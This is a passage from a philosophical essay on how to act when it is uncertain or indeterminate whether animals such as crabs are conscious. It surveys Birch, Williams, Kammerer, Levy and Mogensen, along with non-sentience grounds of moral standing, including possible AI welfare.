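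Harman needs to separate them, and her account of blame suggests how. Max's view about killing shows that he cares too little about his victims. But a cook who accepts a mistaken theory of consciousness may care a great deal about suffering and look for it in the wrong places. That mistake is much more like the wife's mistake about the poison than like Max's. So doubt about the theory should count, and Harman's cook has a reason to use the spike. A cook who accepted the theory only because it was convenient would have less of an excuse.

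One argument for treating doubt about sentience as moral doubt is that a theory of consciousness, if true, may be necessarily true, meaning true in every possible world, as fundamental moral principles are supposed to be. Someone who dismisses moral doubt because moral truths are necessary would then have to dismiss doubt about consciousness too. But necessity is a bad reason to dismiss either. An engineer who is unsure of a calculation shouldn't open the bridge, even though the truths of arithmetic are also necessary.

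Harman's answer also depends on there being a non-moral truth about what crabs feel. She could not use Muehlhauser's probabilities until someone separated his guesses about the animals from his guesses about his own values. If Tomasik is right that calling a state "suffering" is partly a decision about what to care about, the cook's doubt is partly moral, and it may be impossible to separate the two kinds of guess. Harman would then have to say that the moral part of the doubt gives the cook no reason for caution, and that the cook ought to act on the correct view of what to care about, which further study of crabs would not reveal.

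## When there may be no fact about whether a being is conscious

The cook and the minister have mostly assumed that a crab either feels something or doesn't, even if nobody can tell which. Tomasik questions this, and several philosophers who think consciousness is a physical process have argued that, for many animals, no fact settles whether they are conscious. If this is true of crabs, there is no fact for the cook to discover, and advice for people who don't know the facts may not help.

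Robert Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, illustrates the difference between ignorance and indeterminacy with a promise. Late at a party, someone tells Mary that she will have their vote in an election, and later learns that Fred has much better policies. In one version, the voter can't remember whether they promised, and a recording of the evening might settle the question. In the other, the voter remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous, and the voter was neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. A recording wouldn't help, because it is indeterminate whether there was a promise. It seems odd to gather evidence, or to hope for one answer, when we know that there is no answer.

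### Borderline cases

*Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Michael Tye, points out that nearly every physical theory of consciousness implies borderline cases. If consciousness consists in the brain broadcasting information widely, for example, then brains can do this to a greater or lesser extent, and any exact point at which consciousness begins would be arbitrary. Yet consciousness doesn't seem to allow borderline cases, because even a faint feeling is still a feeling.

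Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline Consciousness* that there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates the conscious from the non-conscious, or some cases are indeterminate. He thinks anyone with a mainstream scientific view of consciousness should reject the first three.

Tye is so sure that consciousness has no borderline cases that he accepts a version of the second, on which even fundamental particles have a simple form of consciousness. On his view, an animal inherits this consciousness only if its parts form mental representations that are ready to guide action. The review replies that it can be vague whether the parts are arranged in this way, so Tye still faces borderline cases. It compares consciousness with life. In the nineteenth century, many people would have said that a thing either has the vital force or lacks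 it. Now that we no longer believe in a vital force, we can call a virus borderline alive.

The review also suggests why a borderline experience is so hard to imagine. Imagining a feeling from the inside means putting ourselves in a state resembling it, so an attempt to imagine a borderline experience would at best be borderline successful. Given this explanation, our failure to imagine one seems to be only weak evidence that consciousness has no borderline cases.

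A few borderline cases would cause few problems for ethics. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, calls this kind of indeterminacy mild. Suppose consciousness depends on a certain layer of the neocortex. That layer evolved gradually, so some extinct ancestors of mammals probably had a borderline case of a layered cortex. But every living mammal clearly has a neocortex, so nobody has to decide how to treat the borderline animals.

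Mild indeterminacy can still arise within a single life. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty imagines a zygote developing in an artificial incubator. At some stage we would start to give it a higher moral status than a cat, but it is hard to believe that this happens at a particular millisecond. But we can usually say what to do well before and well after the doubtful period.

### Why the indeterminacy may cover most animals

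Birch, who also led the review of the evidence on crabs, argues that a popular form of materialism leads to a much worse result, in which it is indeterminate whether a great many birds, fish and octopuses are conscious.

The ethical part of the argument is what he calls the higher priority principle. If a being's interests register in its conscious experience, they deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. The principle is weaker than sentientism, because it allows that a non-conscious being might have some moral status. It also leaves open whether the conscious being's interests always come first or merely count for more.

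The word "register" is meant to handle two awkward cases. One is Chalmers's conscious being that never feels good or bad. Birch thinks it would be wrong to give this being's interests low priority, since it can still be aware that its projects are succeeding or failing. The other, from Andrew Lee, is an animal whose only experience is of slight brightness. That experience has nothing to do with how the animal's life is going, so it probably doesn't give the animal any extra priority.

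For many animals, the remaining question is whether they feel anything. Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid, and they groomed the injured spot until a local anaesthetic took effect. They also came to avoid a chamber where they had been injured and to prefer one where they had received the anaesthetic. Birch takes evidence like this to show that an animal represents some things as good or bad for it. But people seem able to do that unconsciously, as when they work harder for larger sums of money flashed too briefly for them to see.

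Type-B materialism holds that experiences are physical states, but that we think about them using a special concept we get from having them. On this view, a person could know every physical fact about a toothache without being able to deduce that it hurts, although the hurting is nothing over and above those facts. The view appeals to people who think the mind is physical but can't see how to deduce feelings from a description of nerve cells.

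Something has to determine what a concept like this refers to. We can defer to doctors about "arthritis", but we can't defer to experts about consciousness, because textbooks explain it by appeal to our own experience. Our beliefs about consciousness don't help much either. Many of us believe that it can't be reduced to anything physical and that introspection reveals its whole nature, but a type-B materialist thinks those beliefs are false. That leaves little except the states we apply the concept to in our own case, so the concept refers to whatever physical property those states share.

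David Papineau pointed out in 2002 that human conscious states share more than one property that the concept of consciousness could refer to. Birch calls two of them F and N. F is a functional property, one that a state has because of what it does, such as entering a global workspace. N is the neural mechanism that does this job in human brains, probably somewhere in the neocortex. In humans F and N always occur together, so nothing about how we apply the concept to ourselves could make it refer to one and not the other.

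Beings other than humans could have F without N. N may be common to all mammals, but it is unlikely to extend much further, since only mammals have a neocortex. F could be far more widespread. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has written that he wouldn't be surprised to find a similar workspace in all mammals and probably in many birds and fish. Some future AI systems might have F too. If an animal has F but not N, Papineau thinks there is no fact about whether it is conscious. Ned Block thinks there is a fact about whether consciousness is F or N but that we can't know it, in which case there is a fact about the animal that the cook doesn't know.

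Birch combines the two parts and concludes that for many animals it is indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority. Research on crabs can still be useful, because a crab that lacks both F and N would definitely not be conscious, and the cook could stop worrying about its feelings. The cook would run out of facts to discover only if crabs turned out to have F.

### Attempts to fix what "conscious" refers to

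Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion with an analogy. Imagine a person who calls some places "that sort of neighbourhood". Where this person lives, the phrase fits exactly the areas with little poverty, which also happen to be the areas where few people own guns. In another country, some areas have little poverty but many guns. To find out whether the phrase applies to them, we could take the person there, or show them pictures, and see what they say. Even if we never do, there may be a fact about what they *would* say.

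Carruthers thinks "conscious" works in the same way, except that this test isn't available, because nobody can try out a crab's mental states from the inside and report whether they are conscious. He also denies that there is any fact about what a person would report if they could. So nothing extends the concept from our own states to the crab's.

Nicholas Shea replies that we also use concepts to make predictions. The person might say, "It's that sort of neighbourhood, so somebody will soon pick up the litter." If low poverty explains why this prediction tends to come true, and low gun ownership doesn't, the phrase refers to low poverty. We make similar predictions about consciousness, such as that people will tend to remember things they consciously saw and forget things they saw unconsciously.

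Birch answers that F and N explain these predictions equally well. Low poverty and low gun ownership are separate things that happen to occur together, but N is how a human brain carries out F. A psychologist can explain our memories by how F is connected to memory, and a neuroscientist by how N is connected to the nerve cells involved in memory. To decide between F and N, we would need successful predictions about consciousness in animals that have F without N. But we can't count any prediction about an octopus's consciousness as successful without first assuming that the octopus is conscious.

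That reply seems right about F and N, but it works less well for the version of the problem that worries Carruthers most, which is how closely an animal's workspace has to resemble a human one. Birch grants that Shea's method may help there, because one description of the workspace may include just enough detail to explain the predictions.

Other theories of mind avoid this argument. A dualist thinks that consciousness is the non-physical thing it seems to be, so the concept refers to something definite. But a dualist then has to explain how we could find out which animals are conscious. Some physicalists also think the problem is smaller than it looks. Dung argues in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* that physicalists need to accept only limited indeterminacy, which would be compatible with consciousness having a central place in ethics. Birch's conclusion is far from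 certain, but it rests on a view of the mind that many people find attractive for other reasons.

### Choosing when no answer is correct

If it is indeterminate whether a crab is conscious, it may be indeterminate whether the cook objectively ought to spike it. The cook still has to do something, and Williams proposes that a person may choose any option that isn't *determinately* wrong. Suppose the voter votes for Mary. A critic who says that this was wrong has to claim that there was no promise, so a person who takes no side on whether there was a promise can't criticise the voter.

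On Williams's account, the voter has to make a judgement call about whether words like those amount to a promise and then stick to it on later occasions, rather than pick an answer at random each time. Williams admits that this should leave us queasy, because the voter could easily have made the opposite call and would then have thought it wrong to vote for Mary.

*Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017) gives a counterexample to Williams's rule. Its case is about a woman who may or may not survive a journey through a strange cabinet, but a similar one can be made with crabs. Suppose a cook can return a live crab to the sea, spike it, or boil it alive, and that spiking is no trouble. If "conscious" means F, and crabs have F, returning the crab is best, spiking it is next best and boiling it is worst. If "conscious" means N, crabs aren't conscious, so spiking and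 boiling are equally good, and both are better than returning the crab, which would waste it. Boiling is then tied for best on one reading, so it isn't determinately wrong, and Williams's rule allows it. But there is no reason to choose boiling, because spiking is better on one reading and just as good on the other.

The obvious repair is to rule out any option that another beats in this way. That is enough for the cook, but it leaves open whether the minister should compromise. Suppose crabs have F, and the two columns of the minister's earlier table now represent two ways of making "conscious" precise. Stunning still isn't best in either column, so Williams's rule forbids it and allows the other two options.

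Bales doesn't decide whether this kind of compromise is acceptable, but he says that people who accept it should add up each option's value across the readings and choose the option with the highest total. Boiling then scores −100 + 10 = −90, stunning −5 + 8 = 3 and stopping the trade 0, so the minister should require stunning. Adding the values this way gives the two readings equal weight. The minister could give one of them more weight, but that weight wouldn't be a probability, because there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about.

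Dunaway (2017), in *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning*, outlines a similar idea, that people should maximise expected moral value when ethics is vague. But he warns that what this recommends depends on which theory of vagueness is true. Williams shows how much difference the theory can make. An example is the rule "count the suffering of every being that is truly conscious", applied to a crab whose consciousness is indeterminate. Some philosophers think indeterminate claims are neither true nor false, and on their view the rule gives the crab no protection. Others think such claims are both true and false, so the crab gets full protection. Still others think truth comes in degrees, so the suffering of a crab that is conscious to degree 0.6 might count for 0.6 of what it otherwise would.

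On a fourth view, vagueness is only a kind of ignorance, because there is an exact boundary between conscious and non-conscious animals but we can't know where it lies. We would then face ordinary uncertainty, and would again have to ask whether it is factual or moral. Williams, like Harman, thinks only factual uncertainty should affect the decision. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if a borderline condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the alternative is certain to be worth 0.8. If the doubt is factual and the chances are even, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so we should take the alternative. If the doubt is moral, the outcome is worth either 1 or 0 and we can't tell which, so we don't know what we ought to do.

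### Four rules for animals of indeterminate status

Birch considers four rules for animals whose consciousness is indeterminate. The first adapts Williams's rule. The other three start from the precautionary approach he favours for ordinary uncertainty about sentience, and differ only when two animals' interests conflict. Suppose a barn is on fire and there is time to save either a dog, which is definitely conscious, or a hen, which has F but not N.

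| Rule | How to treat the hen when nothing conflicts | Dog or hen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As conscious or as non-conscious, but consistently | Depends on the earlier choice |
| 2 | As conscious wherever it might suffer | Its indeterminate status makes no difference |
| 3 | As conscious wherever it might suffer | The dog always comes first |
| 4 | As conscious wherever it might suffer | The dog counts for more |

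Under the first rule, a farmer may decide once and for all that "conscious" means N, and then treat every hen, fish and octopus as though it felt nothing. Another farmer may decide the opposite and think the first one monstrous. Williams's rule was easier to accept when the judgement call was about one drunken promise than it is here, where a single arbitrary decision could settle how someone treats most of the animal kingdom.

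Birch makes the problem worse by imagining a species of bird that evolves to reason about ethics as well as we do. The birds look inward and form their own concept of consciousness. It is indeterminate between F and N\*, the nerve mechanism for F in bird brains, just as ours is between F and N. Under the first rule, a bird could decide that only beings with N\* are conscious. It would then give humans no more priority than things that behave like humans but feel nothing. If we would object to the bird's reasoning, it is hard to see how to defend the farmer's.

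The second rule handles the bird better. The bird would have to treat humans as conscious wherever we might suffer, just as we would have to treat hens as conscious wherever they might. Birch objects that the rule ignores a difference that seems to matter. Suppose we can rescue only one of two animals from torture, and one is definitely conscious while the other's consciousness is indeterminate. We definitely ought to help the first, but it is indeterminate whether the second has the same claim on us. It seems plausible that definite obligations should take priority.

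The third rule is consistent with that thought because it always puts the definitely conscious animal first. Taken literally, it means a dog's slightest interest would outweigh the agony of any number of hens. It also fails with the bird, which could use the rule to put every sparrow before every human. The fourth rule is less extreme, since enough hens could outweigh a dog. But the bird could still discount our interests, and nobody has a principled way to decide how large the discount should be.

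Birch finds all four rules troubling, but the second seems much the least bad. The dog's status is definite and the hen's is not, but only because we formed our concept of consciousness by attending to brains like the dog's. The hen's case shows how little the concept's origin should matter. The rule also doesn't imply that a hen's life is worth as much as a child's, because the child may have plans, friendships and a longer future, and these can still count in the child's favour.

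Someone might defend the other rules as ordinary loyalty, a different argument that would apply just as well if hens were definitely conscious. Parents may put their own children first, so perhaps mammals may put mammals first, and birds may put birds first.

### Whether morality itself could be vague

A realist may find it hard to believe that there is no definite answer to how much a hen's pain matters. Dung notes that realism is, strictly speaking, compatible with some indeterminate moral facts, but that people drawn to realism will dislike settling so many moral questions by convention.

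Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that robust moral realists have to accept vague moral facts if any moral questions are vague. These realists hold that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world, regardless of how we think or talk about them. In one of her examples, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for a second but not for five minutes, and no exact number of seconds seems to mark the limit.

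We can explain why a word like "bald" is vague by saying that people have never agreed on a precise meaning for it. Schoenfield thinks a realist can't say the same about "permissible". She imagines a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them detailed surveys of how their neighbours use the word, and they find that, given this usage, it definitely covers their case. This plainly wouldn't answer their question, as it would if moral vagueness were only unsettled usage.

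The same example counts against the view that there is a sharp but hidden limit. On the best-known version of this view, we can't know the limit because slight changes in how people talk would move it. But the couple could then, in principle, use the surveys to find it. Schoenfield concludes that moral vagueness must come from the world, and would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language. She finds this acceptable, but recognises that others will see it as a reason to reject either robust realism or moral vagueness.

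She mentions one theory that avoids moral vagueness, a utilitarianism on which we must always produce the most pleasure and it is never vague which outcome does. If Birch is right, it can be vague which outcome does, because it can be indeterminate whether a hen feels pleasure at all. Realists like Rawlette and Sinhababu, who find value in experience itself, would then have to accept that moral facts are indeterminate wherever consciousness is.

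Other realists can avoid this problem. Suppose the anthropologist shows the cook surveys in which people's use of the word "conscious" slightly favours F. It would be strange if this made crabs matter more. Birch's indeterminacy is about which of two properties our concept of consciousness picks out, and a robust realist doesn't think that moral importance depends on our concepts. So the realist can ask directly whether F or N gives a being's interests higher priority. If there is an answer, the crab's moral status may be definite even though it is indeterminate whether the crab is conscious.

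The bird gives us some reason to choose F. It is hard to think of a reason to prefer N to N\* except that N is ours. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, makes the related point that moral realism may count against views that tie moral importance closely to human traits, since it would be a suspicious coincidence if the moral truth favoured creatures like us. A constructivist has less to explain, because moral principles that humans construct might well favour humans.

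But the realist has answered whether F matters, when we wanted to know whether the hen feels anything. Someone who thinks that feelings are what matter may not see why a workspace should count when there is no fact about whether the animal that has it feels anything. The remaining doubt would also be moral, since the cook could know all about the crab's nervous system and still not know whether F or N is what counts. On Harman's view, such moral doubt usually gives the cook no reason for caution.

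### Arguing from ethics to the nature of consciousness

Some philosophers would rather give up materialism. In *The metaphysical implications of the moral significance of consciousness*, Cutter (2017) draws conclusions about what consciousness is from how much it matters. According to the Global Priorities Institute, he is among those who have argued that some kinds of physicalism conflict with the special moral importance of consciousness. His 2021 talk, listed by the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics of Consciousness Seminar* (2021), was subtitled "An Axiological Argument against Reductive Materialism" ("axiological" means concerning value).

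Birch doesn't think his argument refutes materialism. If materialism leaves us in a bleak position, we may have a reason to hope it is false, but concluding that it is false would be wishful thinking.

He is right about arguments that rely only on how unwelcome a conclusion would be. But someone can also argue from a moral claim that they have good reason to believe. If Birch's reasoning about F and N is sound, three claims can't all be true: that type-B materialism is true, that conscious beings' interests deserve higher priority, and that every animal either definitely deserves that priority or definitely doesn't. Evidence for two of them is then evidence against the third.

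How much an inconsistency among three claims should lower our confidence in one of them depends on how confident we were in each to begin with. Suppose someone has credences of 0.6 in materialism, 0.9 in the priority principle and 0.8 in the claim that every animal's status is definite, and treats the three as independent. Their credence that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. Once they learn that the three can't all be true, their credence in materialism should fall to (0.6 − 0.432)/(1 − 0.432), or about 0.30. If their credence in definite status had been 0.3, their credence in materialism would fall only to about 0.52.

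A moral belief can be evidence about the mind, but we need some independent reason to think that every animal's status is definite. Schoenfield argues that robust realism allows moral facts to be vague, so robust realism doesn't supply that reason. Moral certainty about particular cases doesn't supply it either. Many people are surer that it is wrong to set fire to a pigeon for fun than they are of any theory of consciousness, but largely because they already believe that pigeons feel pain. The claim that burning the pigeon is wrong is a mixed moral truth that depends on whether pigeons feel pain, so it would be circular to infer from it that they definitely do.

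An argument from the importance of consciousness in general avoids this circle because it starts from a pure moral claim. Its premises might be that the difference between feeling and not feeling is enormously important, and that no difference between two very similar arrangements of nerve cells could be so important. It would follow that feeling is more than an arrangement of nerve cells. The second premise is the weak one. A materialist will reply that a toothache is an arrangement of nerve cells and is exactly as bad as we always thought. Similarly, it still matters just as much whether a patient is alive, even though viruses are neither clearly alive nor clearly lifeless.

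We could also keep materialism and give up the priority principle. François Kammerer uses much the same conflict to argue that consciousness doesn't have the moral significance most people give it.

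## Views on which moral standing does not depend on consciousness

If consciousness isn't what makes a being matter, the cook may not have to find out whether crabs are conscious. Philosophers have proposed other grounds for moral standing (also called moral status), including having desires, making rational choices and behaving in certain ways. Some of these are much easier to observe than consciousness. But an alternative helps the cook only if it is plausible and we can tell whether crabs meet it.

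### The argument from materialism

Kammerer's *Ethics without sentience. Facing up to the probable insignificance of phenomenal consciousness* starts from materialism about the mind. When we attend to a toothache, it seems to be a simple quality that we know directly, and nothing like the activity of nerve cells. A materialist has to say this appearance is at least partly wrong.

Some materialists hold that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist but only seems to, a view called illusionism. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) rejects the special properties that people have traditionally thought make experience conscious. Veit and Browning point out in *Defending Sentientism* that leading illusionists don't deny that people suffer, though critics who find the view morally objectionable often take it to deny consciousness altogether. On the illusionists' view, someone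 with toothache really is in a state that makes them wince and ring the dentist, but they are mistaken if they think this state has a further, indescribable quality. According to weak illusionism, a milder view, consciousness exists but differs from how it seems.

Kammerer thinks consciousness is probably not morally special if it either doesn't exist or is a physical process that we misperceive. In the first case, it can't be what makes anyone matter. In the second, there may often be no fact about which animals have it, and we also lose our best reason for thinking it special.

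That reason is that pain seems obviously bad. But people have often been morally certain and wrong: most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing wrong with slavery in itself, and Kant thought masturbation was very wrong. Pain looks like a safer case because we only have to attend to it to see that it is bad. Yet if introspection misleads us about what our experiences are, we have less reason to trust it about their value. Suppose scientists found that consciousness is the brain broadcasting information widely. We would then need a reason to think that broadcasting information matters so much, and the fact that it seemed to matter when we looked inward would be a weak one.

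Kammerer compares this with belief in God. Someone who decides that "God" is only a name for the whole of nature loses their reason to obey God, which was that God is perfectly good. He concludes only that the special importance of consciousness is no better supported than many other moral beliefs, not that pain is harmless. The argument is a particular problem for realists who find value in felt experience itself.

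### How far introspection can be trusted

Dung replies that considerations other than introspection also support the importance of consciousness. We use anaesthetics largely because conscious pain is much worse than whatever the body registers without consciousness. We worry that a patient who is awake but paralysed may be unhappy, but we don't worry about this with a patient in a coma. A being in pain also seems to have an interest in the pain stopping, and ignoring a being's interests for no good reason seems to wrong it.

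He also thinks that a materialist can trust introspection about some things. We know by introspection when we are in pain or seeing something red. The mistakes all seem to involve the idea that experience isn't physical. The judgment that pain is bad doesn't involve that idea. It amounts to "whatever this is, it's bad", which could be true whether or not the pain is a physical process.

In his reply, *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) argues that even a limited failure of introspection matters if we began by thinking it nearly infallible. In the same way, finding one more mistake in the Bible matters little to someone who already reads it as a mixture of history and error, but a lot to someone who thinks every word is literally true. The badness of pain also seemed certain partly because we seemed to know our pains directly, and the materialist thinks introspection is mistaken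 about that. Kammerer admits that it is hard to say how much justification is left.

It is still very plausible after this exchange that pain is bad. But if we only point at the pain and call it bad, as Dung suggests, we haven't identified *what* about it is bad. It might be the feeling, the frustrated wish for it to stop, or the disruption of everything else the person is trying to do. These nearly always occur together in humans but might not in a crab, so the cook can't settle which of them is bad by remembering what a burn is like.

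They also disagree about how strong a claim needs defending. Dung defends only the claim that consciousness sometimes contributes to a being's moral standing or to how good or bad a situation is. Kammerer replies that this claim is too weak to guide anyone. Being a man may contribute to having rights, since men are human, but it doesn't give men any rights that women lack. Similarly, conscious pain might matter without mattering more than the most similar unconscious state. The cook needs to know whether consciousness makes a large difference, which Dung's claim leaves open.

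Dung responds to indeterminacy by recommending a form of materialism on which our ordinary beliefs about consciousness help determine which physical property the word "consciousness" refers to. One such belief is that people who report seeing something are usually conscious of it. Kammerer answers that our shared beliefs don't determine a single property. Many people think that a nation whose citizens imitated a brain by passing messages to each other wouldn't be conscious, which suggests that neurons are essential to consciousness. Many also think that they would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons with silicon parts that did the same job, which suggests that neurons aren't essential.

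Our thinking of consciousness as one definite thing doesn't make the word "consciousness" refer to one definite thing. Someone who keeps meeting identical twins who both call themselves Bob may be sure that Bob is one person, even though the name doesn't refer to one twin rather than the other.

### Whether an unconscious being could matter

In *Non-human moral status*, Shepherd doesn't assume materialism. He once defended a view based on consciousness and still finds it appealing, but he no longer trusts the judgment that a being must be conscious to matter. When people ask whether an unconscious mind could have any value, they usually imagine their own mind without consciousness. But we can introspect only conscious states, so we couldn't discover value in unconscious states this way even if it existed. Our failure to find any is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

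Veit and Browning reply that talking about pain that nobody feels is a misuse of words. They accept that an unconscious system might evaluate things, as even simple machines do, but they see no reason why the results would matter *to* the system, and they think the critics have to provide one. Both sides are partly right, because our ignorance of unconscious minds is a reason to be less confident that they have no value, but not a reason to think that they have some.

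Shepherd's positive argument compares two imagined creatures, both unconscious. The first is about as simple as a snail, and many people would see nothing wrong with exterminating it to clear a field for a mediocre music festival. The second raises its young, looks after its companions and carries out long-term plans. Shepherd is inclined to think that the second deserves protection, because its life contains things such as achievement and care that many philosophers count as good in themselves.

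Veit and Browning's best reply is that a list of what makes a life go well doesn't determine whose lives count. Friendship may be good for every conscious being, whether or not it brings pleasure, and still be worth nothing to a being with no experiences. So we can't infer from the list that beings without experiences have moral standing, though this doesn't explain away the feeling that something would be wrong with the extermination.

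Shepherd expects his arguments to persuade few people to give up their view. He asks only that lawmakers who have become less sure of it also consider features other than consciousness. He mentions DishBrain, a system in which researchers connected living neurons to a grid of electrodes and placed them in a simulated game of Pong. The researchers reported that the neurons learned from feedback. Someone who asks only whether such a system is conscious might overlook a simple kind of agency that deserves attention in its own right.

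### What a mind does

Neil Levy offers a fuller alternative in *The value of consciousness*. He proposes that much of what matters about us depends on what our mental states do and represent, which may not be enough to make them conscious. In *Consciousness Ain't All That* (2024), he adds that his own experiences, apart from pain, seem rather faint compared with what other people describe, and that he would prefer this not to make killing him less wrong.

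Much of the case for basing moral standing on consciousness comes from a thought experiment by Charles Siewert, which Uriah Kriegel has adapted. God offers you a life of astonishing achievement, on condition that you never have another experience. Your thinking and behaviour will otherwise stay the same. Kriegel would find this no better for himself than being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy suspects that this reaction is partly a product of our time. The Greeks of Homer's poems prized glory so highly that they might have accepted the offer for their own sakes.

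He also argues that philosophers often use consciousness to explain what something else could explain. They say that others must respect us because conscious experience gives each of us a private point of view. But a thought about giraffes is just as private whether or not it feels like anything to have it. Access consciousness may be what matters. A mental state has it when its information is available to the whole system for things like reasoning, speech and planning.

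In an example from Gwen Bradford, a prisoner wants his children to flourish, and they do, but he has no way of finding out. He would clearly be better off if he were aware of it. Levy points out that the prisoner lacks information, so the example doesn't show that he also needs a feeling.

Some of Levy's opponents think that consciousness gives a being a dignity that forbids us to trade its welfare for anyone else's. Levy objects that mice are almost certainly conscious, so on this view we would be wrong to trap even a few of them to protect grain that many people depend on. Saying that richer experience gives a being more standing doesn't obviously help. A mantis shrimp has at least twelve kinds of light-detecting cell and humans have three kinds for colour, so for all we know the shrimp's visual experience is richer than ours. Levy's objection is a good one against the claim about dignity,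 but not against the much weaker principle that suffering counts.

Levy says that his approach avoids the obstacles to finding out who is conscious. *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* (Levy 2020) similarly argues that there is less room to doubt that arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, have the relevant mental states than that they are conscious. This is partly right, since scientists can study whether a crab combines information from several senses, and Birch and colleagues were already confident that it does.

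But a modern car also combines information from several sensors and uses it to control the brakes, and hardly anyone thinks we could wrong the car. So we would have to decide how widely a system must share information, and for what purposes, before the system matters morally. That is a moral question, so more experiments on crabs can't answer it. On Harman's view, the cook may even be worse off, having replaced a doubt that calls for care with a moral doubt, which doesn't.

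### What a being wants

Kammerer suggests that pain is bad, at least in standard cases, because the animal wants it to stop. He argues that we can define a desire by what it does, so we don't need introspection to know what to look for. He doesn't expect desires to divide beings neatly into those that matter and those that don't. On some views, bacteria value things in the most basic way, while a person can want something to thrive and also want to keep wanting it to thrive. He thinks more sophisticated desires matter more.

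Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply this approach to software. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues described in 2023. A language model guides each villager, and a file stores the villager's goals and observations as sentences. One villager, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

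Whether the villager *wanted* to hold the party depends on what a desire is. They compare several theories.

| Theory of desire | What it takes to want something | Whether the being must be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Being disposed to act, and perhaps think, in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true | No |
| Interpretationism | Behaving in a way that makes best sense if one wants it | No |
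| Wide dispositionalism | Also being disposed to have certain experiences | Yes, for clear cases |
| Hedonic theory | Being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening | Apparently yes |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour theories of desire that don't require consciousness. For example, it seems possible to want to do one's duty without taking pleasure in it. We could also probably tell that visiting aliens had desires before we knew whether they were conscious. If such desires are enough for a being to have welfare, then some existing software has welfare, and crabs very probably do too.

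That conclusion holds only if a desire is worth satisfying even when it is just a tendency to act. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, retells Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't enjoy it or think it does any good. His disposition explains what he does but doesn't make it sensible, and it is hard to believe that we would benefit him by turning on a few more radios. Mogensen thinks that nothing can be good for a being if it always leaves that being cold, and concludes that only desires that involve some positive feeling contribute to welfare.

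If such feelings must be conscious, the cook still faces the original question under the desire theory. If they needn't be, we have to explain how an unconscious feeling differs from a mere tendency to approach or avoid things. Desires also have borderline cases of their own. Dung points out that, for a physicalist, any plausible ground of moral standing has them.

The theory still affects what is worth finding out about crabs. The evidence was thin on whether crabs weigh harm against reward and whether an injured crab will seek out a painkiller. A sentientist would treat these behaviours as indirect signs of a feeling that might be absent. But if desires matter whether or not they are felt, the behaviours would be close to direct evidence of the desires that matter, and a few good experiments might resolve most of the doubt.

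### Autonomy without feeling

Mogensen also describes a way for a being to matter even if nothing is good or bad for it. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what she has reason to do, usually judges well, and acts on her judgments. On his view she has no welfare, because she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain, but he argues that we could still wrong her.

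Much of what we owe each other has little to do with welfare. It would be wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the extra protein would do them good and they avoid meat only for moral reasons. It would also be wrong to kill people who want to live, even if more life would bring them no benefit. The explanation in both cases seems to be that people are entitled to direct their own lives. If so, it is hard to see why Artemis shouldn't have the same entitlement.

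Mogensen tests this with beings that Chalmers calls Vulcans, which are conscious and intelligent but have no good or bad feelings. It would be monstrous to kill any number of them to give a hamster a juicy berry. He doubts that consciousness alone explains this. An animal fixed to the seabed whose only experience was a low, muffled tone would be conscious too, but it doesn't seem to matter much more than an unconscious one.

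This argument gives Veit and Browning some of what they asked for, a reason why a being without felt interests might count. But it doesn't fully separate moral standing from consciousness. Vulcans are conscious, and Mogensen thinks that autonomy may itself require consciousness. Autonomy involves having justified beliefs about the world, and experience may be part of what justifies them. People with blindsight can often guess correctly whether an object is in a part of their visual field where they see nothing, but they don't seem justified in *believing* that it is there. If he is right, we would have to settle whether Artemis is conscious before we knew whether she was autonomous.

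Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, want to avoid that question. They use John Rawls's account of a citizen as someone with two moral powers: a sense of justice (roughly, the ability to cooperate on fair terms) and the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth living for. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system with no experiences could be a person. They don't think any current system is a person, or that future systems will acquire the two powers without deliberate design.

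Howells-Whitaker and Lazar choose this account partly because citizens who disagree deeply about the mind could all accept it. That is a good reason to use it in politics. A moral realist can agree and still object that a standard everyone can accept may not cover everyone who matters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't deny that sentience may be important.

They also recognise that we would have to decide whether a system really had the two powers or only appeared to. A chatbot can write an essay on justice without being moved by justice. We might learn more by watching how a system acted over a long period, especially when acting fairly put it at a disadvantage, and that seems easier than detecting an experience. But people could still disagree about whether being moved by justice involves anything more than how a system reasons and acts.

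None of this helps the cook much, because a crab almost certainly has no sense of justice and nobody in this debate thinks that only autonomous beings matter. Mogensen holds that having a welfare is also enough for moral standing, so the cook still has to ask whether anything can be good or bad for a crab. Whether it is wrong to boil the crab still depends on whether it can feel pain. Shepherd quotes a similar suggestion from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, that an AI system that can't feel pain has no right not to be caused pain but might have a right to freedom.

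### How a being behaves

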